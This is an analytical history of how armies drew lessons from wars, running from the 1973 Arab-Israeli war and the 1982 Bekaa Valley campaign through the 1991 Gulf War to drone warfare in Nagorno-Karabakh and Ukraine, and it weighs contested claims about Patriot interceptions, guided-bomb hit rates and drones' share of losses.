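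Starry succeeded DePuy at the training command in 1977, after another visit to the Golan battlefields. He developed a doctrine, AirLand Battle, in which aircraft and long-range artillery would hit enemy formations far behind the front while ground units counterattacked. On the Golan, Israeli aircraft had helped keep Syrian infantry and supplies from reaching the leading tanks. The army adopted AirLand Battle in the 1982 edition of the manual.

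Kaufman (2012), in *Continuity and Evolution*, disputes historians' usual account that officers rejected DePuy's manual and replaced it. He finds no evidence that the critics caused the change, and notes that Starry helped write the 1976 edition and approved the 1982 one. He also cites the historian Saul Bronfeld, who judged in 2008 that civilian reformers campaigning for mobile warfare had negligible influence. Kaufman is persuasive about who had the authority to change the manual, but Starry almost certainly knew of the complaints that Haig and others had put in writing.

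### The Bekaa Valley, June 1982

Syria continued to rely on the kind of ground-based air defense that had served it in 1973. When Israel invaded Lebanon in June 1982 to drive out the Palestine Liberation Organization, Syria had nineteen batteries of SA-2, SA-3 and SA-6 missiles and about four hundred guns in the Bekaa Valley. According to the military history blog Weapons and Warfare, Syria had only slightly upgraded the larger missiles since 1973, and their crews were careless.

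On 9 June the Israeli air force attacked. Small drones with television cameras had located the batteries, and decoys flew ahead of the aircraft to get the Syrians to switch on their radars. The Israelis jammed the radars, fired missiles that homed in on their signals, and bombed the blinded batteries. By most accounts, the Israelis destroyed 17 of the 19 batteries that day and the rest soon afterwards. The Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Bekaa Valley War* counts all 19 as destroyed that day, with no Israeli losses. Syrian fighters took off to defend the batteries, and according to *Airpower in 20th Century*, Syria lost about 90 aircraft in three days of air combat without shooting down an Israeli aircraft.

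In 1973 the same types of missile had kept Israeli aircraft off the battlefield, and the Israelis had no jamming equipment for the SA-6. By 1982 they had spent years working out how to defeat the SA-6, and they chose the day of the attack. Clary (1988), in *The Bekaa Valley*, a US Air Force case study, credits a combined-arms effort for one of the most lopsided operations in modern warfare.

Air defences remained dangerous to less prepared attackers. In December 1983 the US Navy sent 28 aircraft against Syrian positions in Lebanon and lost two. Trench Art calls the raid a disaster. The pilots had flown into the same defences in daylight with little time to plan.

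### Why tanks survived the missile

Armies changed their tactics first because they could do so in days, whereas better protection took longer. By 1982 Israel had fitted some of its tanks with reactive armour, boxes that hold explosive between metal plates. An anti-tank missile punches through steel with a thin jet of metal from a shaped charge. When the jet strikes a box, the explosive throws the plates across the jet's path and breaks it up. The Soviet army soon fitted similar boxes to its tanks, while American designers gave the new M1 tank layered armour that resisted such jets.

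Missile designers responded by putting two charges in one warhead, a small one to set off the explosive reactive armour and a larger one to attack the tank behind it. Missiles remained dangerous, and Syrian helicopters knocked out some Israeli tanks in Lebanon with them. Tanks still led the main attacks in 1982 and 1991. In 1991, American and British armoured forces lost very few vehicles to an Iraqi army that was much less well trained and equipped.

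The warning about lethality lasted because it stayed true even after armies acted on it. An unsupported tank was as vulnerable in 1982 as in 1973, and so was an aircraft without jamming or escorts. Forecasts of the end of the tank and the attack aircraft also depended on nobody finding a way to counter the missile, but the Israelis had begun to find one within the first week of the 1973 war. The countermeasures were expensive, since an air force now needed drones, decoys and special missiles to bomb a bridge safely.

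The CIA was too hopeful in thinking it safe to say that no large modern army would again send unsupported tanks against massed infantry. On New Year's Eve 1994 Russia sent armoured columns into the Chechen capital, Grozny, with too little infantry, and one brigade lost most of its tanks.

### Did the army learn, or find what it wanted?

DePuy called the 1973 war a "marvelous springboard" for revising doctrine, which suggests that he already knew what changes he wanted. He had believed since the Second World War that some troops must fire while others move. He cited Israeli experience to defend an armoured infantry carrier that was already one of the army's top purchases. He also treated Korea and Vietnam, where infantry had done most of the fighting, as exceptions to the general trend of war.

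Tovy argues that the resulting manual's Active Defense resembled the Egyptian plan more than Israeli practice, with its prepared positions, massed anti-tank fire and caution about attacking. The Israelis had counterattacked even when defending. His evidence is mostly the resemblance, since neither the 1976 nor the 1982 edition mentions the war, and he accepts that the war was one influence among many. Alessi-Friedlander (2016), in *Learning to Win when Fighting Outnumbered*, sees a stronger Israeli influence in the 1982 edition. He finds that the US Army wrote Israeli boldness into its doctrine but never fully practised it, because the two armies had such different cultures.

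Tomlinson (2022), in *The influence of foreign wars on U.S. domestic military policy*, is more favourable, arguing that study of the war greatly improved American doctrine and equipment. The evidence supports this view more on the speed and scale of the reform than on the novelty of its ideas. Without the war, DePuy would probably have rewritten the manual later and with less support. Similarly, evidence from Spain favoured an idea about panzer divisions that German officers already held. DePuy and the German officers had been right before these wars, but an army with the wrong idea might have become just as confident after studying the same war.

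Of the testbed wars from Lissa to 1973, the 1973 war still has the best claim to success. Israel gave the Americans good access to its commanders and to captured Soviet equipment, and the US Army changed its training, purchases and doctrine as a result. DePuy had prepared the army to fight at short notice and win while badly outnumbered. In the next war, in 1991, it had to do neither, because the United States had more than five months to assemble its forces in Saudi Arabia.

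### The record for 1973

| Lesson | Level | Holder | Next wars, 1982 and 1991 | Verdict | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided missiles have finished the tank | Family of technology | Some commentators | Tanks led the main attacks in both wars | Failed | Misread evidence from unsupported tanks, then countermeasures |
| Surface-to-air missiles have finished the attack aircraft | Family of technology | Some commentators | Aircraft destroyed the Bekaa batteries, and attacked Iraqi troops for weeks | Failed | Countermeasures: drones, decoys, jamming and anti-radar missiles |
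| The air defences of 1973 will work again | Particular weapon | Syria | Israel destroyed all or nearly all the batteries | Failed | Countermeasures, and little modernisation |
| Tanks need infantry and artillery with them | Method of use | Israeli and US armies | Held in both wars | Transferred | Clear evidence that fitted older experience |
| Exposed forces will suffer heavy losses quickly | Effect on how wars go | DePuy and Starry | Held for Syrian batteries and Iraqi armour | Transferred | Weapons went on improving |
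| Hit the enemy's rear formations while fighting at the front | Method of use | Starry; US Army from 1982 | Worked against Iraq; never tried against the Soviet army | Partly | A weaker opponent than the one expected |
| The US Army must win the first battle outnumbered and at short notice | Effect on how wars go | DePuy | Months to prepare in 1991 | Not tested | The expected war in Europe never came |

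## The 1991 Gulf War and the wars that followed

The US Army had spent fifteen years preparing to fight outnumbered in West Germany, and it used the same training, tanks and AirLand Battle doctrine to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, which Iraq had invaded in August 1990. American and allied aircraft bombed Iraqi forces for more than five weeks from 17 January 1991, and the main ground campaign took only the last hundred hours. About 240 of some 795,000 coalition troops died, fewer than one in 3,000. Many of the best-known American analysts had forecast the losses before the war, but the closest published forecast was three times too high, and most were more than ten times too high.

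This surprise made the war itself a testbed. Many observers concluded that a "revolution in military affairs" had begun. They expected guided weapons to destroy armies from a distance, stealth aircraft (built to be hard to see on radar) to reach any target, and the side with better information to win quickly and cheaply. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *A Less than Splendid Little War*, American military leaders presented the war as showing what future wars would be like. In *Desert Storm and the Lessons of Learning*, Collins (1992) expected it to rank with "1914", "Munich" and "Vietnam" as a source of lessons for policymakers. In 1993 the Pentagon cited the success of laser-guided bombs and stealth aircraft when it recommended which weapons to buy.

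### Counting what the Patriots hit

The Patriot was an anti-aircraft missile that the US Army had adapted to shoot down ballistic missiles. Iraq fired Scuds, Soviet-designed ballistic missiles, at Israel and Saudi Arabia, and television viewers saw Patriots explode near the Scuds. According to Time's *Was Gulf War Hardware Oversold?*, General Norman Schwarzkopf, the American commander, put the Patriot's record at 33 out of 33. On 15 February 1991 President George H. W. Bush told workers at the Patriot factory, "Forty-two Scuds engaged, 41 intercepted!"

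The claimed success rate then fell. The House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile System* (1992) lists the official figures: 100 per cent during the war, 96 per cent in testimony soon afterwards, then 80, 70 and 52 per cent. By then the army had high confidence in only 25 per cent. *Operation Desert Storm* (1992), by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office, found strong evidence of success in about 9 per cent of engagements and weaker evidence in another 16 per cent. Nine per cent of the 47 threatening Scuds that Time counted would be about four.

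The first figures could be so wrong without anyone lying. A Patriot explodes near its target and sprays it with fragments, so viewers saw an explosion whether or not it damaged the Scud. The Patriot's computer recorded a "probable kill" when the missile exploded near the Scud's predicted position, even at up to six times the distance at which the fragments were likely to destroy a warhead. Iraq's modified Scuds also broke up as they fell, and crews fired at least 45 per cent of the 158 Patriots at debris or false targets.

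The army's ground checks were weak too. The army assumed that a Patriot had destroyed a warhead unless somebody found damage, but some units never looked. One engineer did the Saudi survey in 24 days, often after people had filled in the craters. Charles Zraket, a former head of the defence research company MITRE, argued that so many Scuds would have flattened whole districts if nothing had stopped them. But some Scuds that no Patriot had engaged also broke up or failed to explode, and many others fell in the desert or the sea.

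Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, studied news video of about 25 Patriot attempts to intercept Scuds and judged that all but two to four had missed by hundreds of metres. The physicist Peter Zimmerman objected that a Scud travels 35 metres between video frames, so a hit can look like a miss. This could explain apparent misses of a few tens of metres, but not of hundreds. Israeli officers, who had their own recordings, credited the Patriot with destroying one warhead and perhaps partly damaging two more.

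The Patriot did better in the next war. In 2003 the US Army credited improved versions with hitting all nine Iraqi missiles they engaged, although Patriot crews also shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. These results do not make the 1991 claims correct, because those claims were about an earlier version of the missile.

### One target, one bomb

Guided bombs performed better than the Patriot, but their makers and the Pentagon exaggerated their success too. The Pentagon reported that 80 per cent of the bombs dropped by the F-117, the first stealth attack aircraft, hit their targets. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997) put the rate at 41 to 60 per cent.

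Much of the gap comes from what each side divided by. A briefing published by NDIA, a defence industry association, gives 1,651 hits from 2,065 bombs dropped, which is 80 per cent. But a planned F-117 mission had only a 75 per cent chance of releasing its bomb, because of cloud or some other failure. As with the ram, the useful figure is a product:

P(hit) = P(release) × P(hit, given release) = 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60

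GAO also found that about a third of the reported hits lacked support or conflicted with other records. Excluding them lowers the hit rate from 60 to about 40 per cent, close to GAO's lower bound. The 80 per cent rate counts only bombs that were dropped, so a planner deciding how many aircraft to send needs the lower range.

Texas Instruments, which made the most advanced laser-guided bomb, advertised "one target, one bomb". In GAO's sample, every target received at least two bombs, and the average was four. Guided weapons made up about 8 per cent of the munitions and 84 per cent of their cost, since a laser-guided bomb cost about 47 times as much as an unguided one. Cloud, smoke, dust and humidity kept the sensors that pilots used to aim guided weapons from seeing targets.

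No F-117 was lost or damaged in the war. GAO gave this record little weight because two types without stealth, the F-111F and the F-16, also lost no aircraft at night and flew at least as many night strikes. Frederick Frostic, a Pentagon official, replied in The Spokesman-Review that GAO had ignored the fact that the more complex weapons were sent against the toughest defences. GAO's own account gives him some support, since it reports that the air force stopped sending large daylight formations of F-16s to Baghdad after losing two on the third day.

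The data could not settle such disputes because American intelligence had assessed the damage to only 357 of 862 strategic targets. GAO did accept that pilots needed clearly fewer guided bombs than unguided ones to destroy a small target. Precision bombing was therefore a real advance, but in 1991 the advance was considerably smaller and more dependent on the weather than the Pentagon's figures implied.

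### Biddle's argument about mistakes

Even an accurate hit rate would not explain why so few coalition soldiers died. The defence analyst Stephen Biddle began with that question in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996). He found the victory itself unsurprising, because Israel had routed its neighbours in 1967, but the coalition's loss rate was less than a tenth of Israel's.

Biddle first tried each of the usual explanations alone. Bombing could not explain the result, because about 2,000 Iraqi tanks and 2,100 other armoured vehicles survived it. Conscripts near the border surrendered in large numbers, but the Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops, fought. Biddle estimates that at least 600 tanks and 600 other armoured vehicles resisted.

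Better tanks alone do not explain the coalition's low losses either. The US Marines attacked mostly in M60 tanks from the 1960s, which lacked the thermal sights that let crews of newer tanks see through dust and darkness, yet they lost fewer tanks than the army did. At the army's training centre in the Mojave Desert, a resident unit playing the enemy with simulated Soviet T-72s almost always beat visiting units in the M1, the newest American tank. Iraqi incompetence alone is not a sufficient explanation either. The British fought badly led Italians in North Africa in 1941, and the Royal Marines fought Argentine conscripts in 1982, yet each attacker's loss rate was at least ten times the coalition's.

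Biddle argued that new weapons had made old mistakes more damaging. His main example is a battle on 26 February near a map line called 73 Easting. Three American cavalry troops, advancing through a sandstorm, destroyed a Republican Guard brigade that had 113 armoured vehicles. Iraqi fire destroyed one American vehicle and killed one soldier.

The Iraqis had piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The piles did not stop shells, and on the flat plain they showed gunners with thermal sights where each tank was. Iraqi outposts sent no warning. After weeks of bombing, crews had learned to leave their tanks and take shelter when they heard explosions, so many tanks were probably empty when the Americans opened fire. An attacker with older sights could not have seen the sand piles through the storm, and a weaker air force would not have driven the crews out of their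 tanks.

Biddle tested this with a computer simulation of the battle that the Institute for Defense Analyses and the US Army had built. The analysts reran it with one or two things changed at a time and 68 American vehicles attacking.

| Change from the real battle | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| Iraqis dig their tanks in properly | 5 |
| Iraqi outposts give warning | About 2 |
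| Iraqis do both | Nearly 50 |
| Americans have no thermal sights | 16 |
| No thermal sights, and Iraqi outposts give warning | 39 |
| No thermal sights and no control of the air | 40 |
| American formation arrives strung out | More than 25 |

If the effects of the two Iraqi corrections added up, the Americans would lose 2 + 3 + 0 = 5 vehicles when the Iraqis made both. In the simulation, they lost nearly 50. With either mistake left uncorrected, the Iraqis still lost the battle, because the thermal sights or the surprise alone was enough to destroy their brigade.

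Biddle concluded that technology was widening the gap between skilled and unskilled armies but had much less effect when both sides were skilled. He expected the results of future wars to vary more, and warned the Pentagon against cutting training to pay for new weapons.

The simulation covers only one battle on open desert, and its corrected Iraqis perform to American standards in everything, including gunnery. The figure of nearly 50 therefore applies to an opponent as good as the Americans, and an Iraqi army that had only learned to dig would have done much worse. Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts objected that Biddle was generalising from a single battle and underrated the effect of bombing on Iraqi performance. He answered that the simulation was only part of his evidence, and that the Iraqis had fought just as poorly in the 1980s against Iran, which posed no serious air threat.

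### Press's reply

The political scientist Daryl Press argued in 1997 that the coalition had so many advantages that either its skill or its technology alone would have produced a rout, without the interaction between the two that Biddle proposed. Biddle's *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (1997) describes this argument in order to refute it.

Press cited the Burqan oil field in Kuwait as an example of skill, because Marines with old equipment beat back an Iraqi counterattack there without loss. Biddle replied that defenders have often repelled clumsy attacks with few losses, and that the coalition's achievement was to attack prepared positions repeatedly and lose almost nobody.

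As evidence for the role of technology, Press cited the battle of Wadi Al Batin, where Iraqi tanks fired on M1s at very short range and mostly failed to hurt them. Biddle replied that the battle showed little about what a skilled defender would do, because at least 76 Iraqi T-72s together scored between four and eleven hits. The Iraqis knocked out four M1s, mostly by hitting the thinner armour on their sides and rear.

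Press and Biddle disagree partly about what needs explaining. Press, who grouped 1991 with 1967 as "one-sided" wars, is probably right about whether the coalition would have won comfortably. Biddle better explains why it lost only one soldier in 3,000, since a skill gap alone had never before produced such a low rate. A government that is ready to go to war only if casualties are tiny needs to know why losses were so low.

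Their theories make different predictions for two kinds of battle that were rare in the war. If Press is right, a skilled army with ordinary weapons should break a badly run but prepared defence with almost no losses, and an army with far better weapons should do the same to a skilled defence. Biddle would expect heavy losses in both. The Marines' attack looks like the first kind, but they had the coalition's air support. The Mojave exercises resemble the second kind and fit Biddle's theory better, though the resident unit knows the ground and nobody fires real shells.

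### More guided bombs and longer wars

Air forces bought guided weapons as fast as they could afford them. The shares of guided munitions below come from GAO for 1991, StrategyPage (2003) for Kosovo and Afghanistan, and Air Force Magazine (2003) for Iraq, where 19,948 of 29,199 munitions were guided.

| Campaign | Guided share | Time to the first result | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwait, 1991 | 8% | 43 days | Saddam Hussein stayed in power |
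| Kosovo, 1999 | About 35% | 78 days | Serbian forces left; NATO troops moved in |
| Afghanistan, 2001 | About 50% | Two months | Twenty years of war, then a Taliban victory |
| Iraq, 2003 | 68% | Three weeks | An insurgency; American forces stayed until 2011 |

The share of munitions that were guided did not rise steadily from war to war. Nearly all the munitions in NATO's short Bosnian campaign of 1995 were guided, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, so the share depends on the size of a campaign as well as the stock of weapons. Even so, the 1991 lesson about guided weapons in general clearly applied to later wars. Much of the rise came from a kit that turned an ordinary bomb into a satellite-guided one, which worked through the cloud and smoke that had stopped laser-guided bombs in 1991.

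The success of stealth in 1991 carried over less completely. On 27 March 1999 a Serbian crew shot down an F-117 with a missile system designed around 1960. The United States lost no other stealth aircraft over Serbia and continued to build new ones.

The share of weapons that were guided shows that air forces learned the lesson, but not whether wars became shorter or cheaper. In 2003 it seemed at first that they had. Late that year Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Precision* (2003) called precision weapons a major factor in the "rapid US victories" in Afghanistan and Iraq. About 140 American service members had died in Iraq by 1 May 2003, when President George W. Bush declared major combat over, and nearly 4,500 had died by the end of 2011. Insurgents hid among civilians and planted roadside bombs, and precision weapons were little help to soldiers who did not know where to aim them.

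The 2006 Lebanon war came closer than Iraq to testing Press's explanation against Biddle's. Israel had far better weapons than Hezbollah, an armed movement backed by Iran, and complete control of the air. Israeli aircraft destroyed many of Hezbollah's long-range rockets on the first night, but Hezbollah fired about 4,000 rockets in 34 days and was still firing many on the last day. On the ground, its well-hidden fighters used modern anti-tank missiles and helped kill about 120 Israeli soldiers. This is roughly what Biddle's theory predicts for a prepared defender who makes fewer mistakes. The test is imperfect, because Israeli ground units had spent years policing the occupied territories and had neglected training for this kind of battle.

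Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 with cruise missiles, guided bombs and a much larger air force than Ukraine's, and seems to have expected to take Kyiv within days. The attack on Kyiv failed within weeks, and the war continued into a fourth year, fought with trenches, artillery and drones. Both sides had precision weapons, but neither had air superiority over the whole front. The war was a harder test than 1991 of the idea that precision weapons make wars short, because each side could adapt, and the idea proved wrong in Ukraine. The 2026 air campaign against Iran later tested the same idea.

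### What Chinese planners took from 1991

China studied the war as a possible target of the same methods, since much of its equipment was similar to Iraq's or older. According to The Diplomat's *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* (2018), the Chinese army's encyclopedia included lessons about controlling the electromagnetic spectrum, air attack as a strategic weapon, deception, deep strikes and cooperation between services. It also stressed logistics, fortifications and minefields. In 1993 China's leaders told the armed forces to prepare for local wars under high-technology conditions.

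The Diplomat article complains that these texts overlooked how superior training contributed to the result. They did call for better personnel, but treated the war mainly as a lesson about technology. If Biddle is right, China could buy weapons as good as its opponent's and still suffer as Iraq did. This is untested, because China has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979.

### A test against a weak opponent

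When one side is much better in every way, observers cannot tell a strong weapon from a weak opponent. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the weapons of 1991 would have routed any army or that they could rout only a bad one. The first theory gives, say, a 95 per cent chance of a rout in Kuwait, and the second gives 90 per cent. After the rout, the probability of the first theory should be

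0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 51 per cent.

The war has changed the probability of the first theory by one point. If the same weapons had routed a skilled army, which the second theory made only 10 per cent likely, that probability would have risen to 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.10) ≈ 90 per cent. These inputs are invented, but they show why a spectacular victory can provide almost no evidence on the question people most want to settle.

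A one-sided war can still reveal a weapon's faults. The coalition had months to prepare, Iraq hardly used jamming, and Iraqi fighters mostly stayed away. GAO argued that problems which appeared despite these advantages deserved special notice. The cloud base over Baghdad is at or below 3,000 feet about 9 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent at Osan in South Korea and 64 per cent at St Petersburg. If laser-guided bombs struggled with cloud over Iraq, they would struggle more in Europe. GAO also reported some experts' warning that satellite guidance, which works in bad weather, might be vulnerable to jamming. Russian jamming later made several satellite-guided weapons much less accurate in Ukraine.

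### The record for 1991

| Lesson | Level | Holder | Next wars, 1999–2022 | Verdict | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided weapons will replace most unguided bombs | Family of technology | US and allied air forces | Share rose from 8% to 68% by 2003 | Transferred | A real advantage, and cheaper guidance that worked through cloud |
| Stealth aircraft can go where they like | Family of technology | US Air Force, Lockheed | One F-117 lost over Serbia; otherwise very few losses | Partly | One-sided evidence, then an opponent who adapted |
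| The Patriot stops nearly all ballistic missiles | Particular weapon | US Army, Raytheon, President Bush | Improved versions did well in 2003 | Partly | Misleading evidence in 1991; a later change made the weapon better |
| Precision and information make wars short and cheap | Effect on how wars go | Many American leaders and analysts | Quick first results in 2001 and 2003, then long wars; failed in Lebanon and Ukraine | Failed | Misread evidence: a weak opponent in open desert |
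| New weapons punish an unskilled army far more than a skilled one | Effect on how wars go | Biddle | Fits Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006 | Transferred, on few cases | He looked for the conditions behind the result |
| China must master high-technology war | Family of technology | Chinese armed forces | No major war | Not tested | None to record |

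## Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020 and Ukraine from 2022

The air force that bombed Iraq in 1991 cost more than most countries could afford. In 2020 Azerbaijan, which had a small air force, did similar damage to Armenian ground forces with drones. Armenia and Azerbaijan had long fought over Nagorno-Karabakh, a region that most states recognise as part of Azerbaijan but that Armenians had held since the 1990s. Azerbaijan attacked on 27 September and won in 44 days. Foreign armies saw the war largely through footage from Azerbaijan's drones. Russia's invasion of Ukraine, fifteen months after the war ended, tested their conclusions.

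### How the drones got through

The best-known drone of the war was the TB2, a Turkish propeller aircraft that carries small guided missiles with a range of up to eight kilometres. Azerbaijan had acquired it only that year but had owned Israeli one-way attack drones for longer.

Azerbaijan first attacked Armenia's air defences. It fitted old An-2 biplanes with remote controls and flew them towards Armenian positions as bait. When Armenian crews switched on their radars to track the biplanes, they gave away their locations, and one-way attack drones and radar-homing missiles struck them. A Turkish system jammed other radars. The National's *Azerbaijan fixes up captured Armenian tanks from Nagorno-Karabakh war* quotes a former Armenian commander who said his side lost half its anti-aircraft weapons on the first morning.

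Most of the remaining weapons posed little threat to a TB2. Hecht (2022), in *Drones in the Nagorno-Karabakh War*, explains that Armenia's short-range missiles had a shorter range than the TB2's own missiles. Soviet engineers had designed the larger systems to track bigger, faster aircraft. Only the Tor, a newer Russian system, was dangerous to the drones, and Armenia had six. Azerbaijan watched one from a safe distance until its crew folded the antenna and drove into a garage, then hit it with one-way attack drones.

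### What the videos left out

*The Air and Missile War in Nagorno-Karabakh*, an analysis by the American think tank CSIS, reports that Azerbaijan posted videos of its drone strikes online and played them on digital billboards in Baku. The videos showed only hits. A hundred such clips could come from 110 attacks or from a thousand, so the drones' success rate can't be calculated from them.

The best check is a list that Oryx (2020), an open-source research group, compiled from photographs and video. It shows 255 Armenian tanks lost, including 146 destroyed and 103 captured. According to the list, TB2s or one-way attack drones destroyed 98 of those 146 tanks, about two-thirds, and 30 of the 34 anti-aircraft missile systems that were destroyed. Because Azerbaijani ground troops captured so many tanks, drones account for only 38 per cent of all the tanks on the list.

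Hecht compared Oryx's images with the totals that Azerbaijan's president, Ilham Aliyev, claimed after the war. The images covered nearly 60 per cent of the equipment that Aliyev listed as destroyed, and drones had destroyed 75 per cent of what they showed. The documented share is therefore

0.60 × 0.75 = 0.45, or 45 per cent.

If drones had also destroyed everything nobody photographed, the share would be 85 per cent. The true figure probably lies between the two, because drones film their own strikes and howitzers do not. Hecht thinks drones did hit most of the unphotographed trucks, which were far behind the front. Aliyev's totals are doubtful. On 7 October Azerbaijan claimed 61 air-defence targets, and two days later cut the total to 27.

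The cameras also recorded Armenian losses far better than Azerbaijani ones. The Dupuy Institute's *Losses in latest Nagorno-Karabakh Conflict* (2020) repeated an interim Oryx count of 177 Armenian tanks lost against 26 Azerbaijani ones, and urged considerable caution. Human losses were much closer, with at least 2,900 Azerbaijanis killed and almost 4,000 Armenians dead or missing. Azerbaijan's first ground attacks failed, and its infantry suffered heavily before it broke through. Hecht counts 563 certain drone kills, or about 13 a day. He concludes that Azerbaijan could not have won as it did without drones, but that they did not make the ground battle easy.

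### Two readings of the war

Many observers thought the 2020 war showed how future wars would be fought. Rubin (2020), in *The Second Nagorno-Karabakh War*, called it a milestone in military affairs and a glimpse of battlefields on which drones and electronic warfare might predominate. Oryx's *A Monument of Victory* (2021) listed 884 targets that TB2 drones had destroyed in several wars, and credited the aircraft with deciding "the fate of nations". Some commentators declared the tank obsolete, as others had after the 1973 Arab-Israeli war. A German defence institute concluded that Germany's forces would hardly have stood a chance against an enemy with Azerbaijan's drones.

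Sceptics thought the new equipment used in Nagorno-Karabakh had confirmed an old lesson. Kofman (2020), an American specialist on the Russian military, wrote that the war broadly confirmed what air power does to a large ground force with poor air defences. He expected defences against drones to catch up eventually, although drones were spreading faster. CACI Analyst (2021) warned against applying the war's lessons to a conflict between great powers, since Armenia and Azerbaijan had mostly old equipment and air forces too small to matter.

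The evidence from Nagorno-Karabakh fitted both readings because, as in Kuwait in 1991, the opponent was weak. Observers needed to see the same drones used against a stronger opponent to tell which reading was right.

### Hiders and finders

Such cases already existed, and Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) used them in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*, which adapts Biddle's argument about skill in land warfare to air warfare. They argue that since the 1960s, missiles and sensors have become so good that an enemy can probably destroy whatever he finds. Each side therefore tries to find the other while staying hidden. Attackers can fly low behind hills, or use jamming and decoys as Israel did over the Bekaa Valley. Defenders can change frequencies, move, and link several radars so that some stay silent while others search. Neither side keeps an advantage for long, and the contest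 rewards skill and expensive supporting equipment.

They set this theory against three claims about drones: that they favour the attacker, that they help weak states against strong ones, and that they make close combat unnecessary. They then looked at Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh. Several of the drone models that succeeded over Nagorno-Karabakh had been shot down over Libya and Syria, where they met better air defences. In Idlib, Syria, Turkey located Syrian soldiers partly through their mobile phones, and it lost much of its advantage when they switched to paper messages. Armenia did better once it began using a Russian jamming system, but the system disrupted Azerbaijan's drones for only four days.

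The other two claims also held up poorly. Azerbaijan was the stronger side, with a defence budget of $2.2 billion against Armenia's $638 million, and Turkey supplied it with drones, jammers and experienced advisers. The decisive battle, for the hilltop city of Shusha, was a close infantry fight. About 400 Azerbaijani special forces spent five days walking there through forests and ravines, then fought some 2,000 Armenians, who had tanks, while fog kept the drones away.

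Hecht was less convinced that better hiding would have helped. Much of the ground had no tall vegetation, drones found vehicles under camouflage nets, and troops who stay hidden cannot bring up reinforcements. He thought armies needed weapons that could shoot drones down and move with the troops. He also thought drones made a large difference to poor states and armed groups, which could buy some air power for the first time.

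Calcara and colleagues limited their study to drones heavier than 600 kilograms. They mentioned the small drones that rebels and the Islamic State had flown in Syria, but judged that these had done little. They concluded by advising states to be cautious about moving towards cheap, small platforms.

### The TB2 over Ukraine

Ukraine had TB2s when Russia invaded in February 2022, and for a few weeks they seemed to prove the enthusiasts right. They struck armoured columns near Kyiv while Russia's air defences were still badly organised, and Ukrainians sang a popular song about them. Mind.ua's summary of a *Forbes* article reports that Oryx credited TB2s with hitting 99 pieces of Russian equipment, including 15 anti-aircraft missile systems, 10 helicopters and seven vessels.

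Russia then organised its air defences and jamming. Ukraine lost at least a dozen TB2s in the first six months. The War Zone's *Ukraine’s TB-2 Bayraktar Drones Are Striking Russian Forces Again* gives 26 losses by March 2022, but that date is probably a year too early. By October 2023 the manufacturer said the aircraft mainly tracked targets and attacked only when it found an opening (Gosselin-Malo, 2023, *Are the once vaunted Bayraktar drones losing their shine in Ukraine*). Colonel Volodymyr Valiukh of Ukrainian military intelligence did not want to call it useless, but found it hard to think of situations in which to use it (Kizilov, 2023, *Bayraktar drones become less efficient on front due to improved air defence*).

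Calcara and colleagues' theory had predicted this. It also allows for Ukraine's later return to TB2 strikes after a long pause, because aircraft can operate again when gaps open in the enemy's air defences.

### The drone that few had forecast

Ukrainian volunteers meanwhile strapped explosives to racing drones. These first-person-view (FPV) drones weigh a few kilograms and cost a few hundred dollars. The pilot watches the view from the drone's camera through goggles and steers the drone into the target. *Evolution Not Revolution* (2024), from the American think tank CNAS, describes how Ukraine pioneered these attacks and Russia copied them by the summer of 2023.

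The think tank still judged in February 2024 that artillery dominated the battlefield. Small drones carried little explosive, needed skilled pilots, and usually only disabled a tank, which artillery or aircraft then had to finish off. This was a fair description of the war so far but a poor forecast, because Ukraine soon used far more drones. *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, Molloy's study for the Australian Army, reports that Ukraine's forces used about 10,000 drones a month in 2024 and more than 200,000 a month in 2025. Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 in 2022 and 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025.

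Price explains much of the difference between the TB2 and the FPV drone. Suppose a TB2 costs $2 million, a low assumption for an aircraft that Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine just brought back its Bayraktar TB-2 drones* calls multi-million-dollar. Losing 26 to destroy 99 targets would then cost

26 × $2,000,000 ÷ 99 ≈ $525,000 per target.

An FPV drone that costs $500 and hits once in ten attempts costs $5,000 per hit. The TB2's cost per hit is about a hundred times higher, though that figure ignores its work as a spotter. An air defence can make the TB2 too costly to use by shooting down a few dozen, but it would have to stop nearly every FPV drone to make those too costly.

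The contest between hiding and finding continued, mostly over radio. Jammers cut the link between pilot and drone, so manufacturers moved from the two main frequency bands of 2023 to many more than jammers could cover. Others sent the signal through a thin optical cable that unwinds behind the drone and cannot be jammed, or added automatic guidance for the final approach. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian drone innovations are likely achieving effects of battlefield air interdiction* reports that Russia's improved drones now hit roads and supplies behind the Ukrainian front. For three years, dense air defences had kept crewed aircraft from making such attacks.

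A shortage of shells also encouraged Ukraine to rely on FPV drones. An army with plenty of artillery, or with air superiority, might need them less.

### How much of the damage drones do

Published figures for drones' share of Russian losses differ partly because they measure different things. Molloy attributes 60 to 70 per cent of damaged and destroyed equipment and about 80 per cent of casualties to drones. The equipment figure matches the one Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds published in February 2025 at RUSI, a British defence institute. Rehman repeats a claim that drones destroy more than 80 per cent of Russian targets. President Zelensky claimed the same share in January 2026, so the figure probably comes from the Ukrainian government.

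Ukraine counts drone hits from video and rewards units for hits they can prove, which gives crews a reason to film every success. This biases the video record toward drone strikes, as in 2020, though the bias is probably weaker now because drones watch much of the front and film artillery strikes too.

Drones very likely cause well over half of Russian losses, but the evidence does not support a precise figure. *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year* (2026), from Ukraine's military news agency ArmyInform, reports 302,000 Russian casualties from drones between January and late October 2026, or about 1,000 a day. Rehman cites a British estimate of 1,023 Russian casualties a day from all weapons in early 2026. Together, these figures imply that drones cause 98 per cent of Russian casualties, which is hard to believe. Either Russian losses rose after February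 or the drone count is too high.

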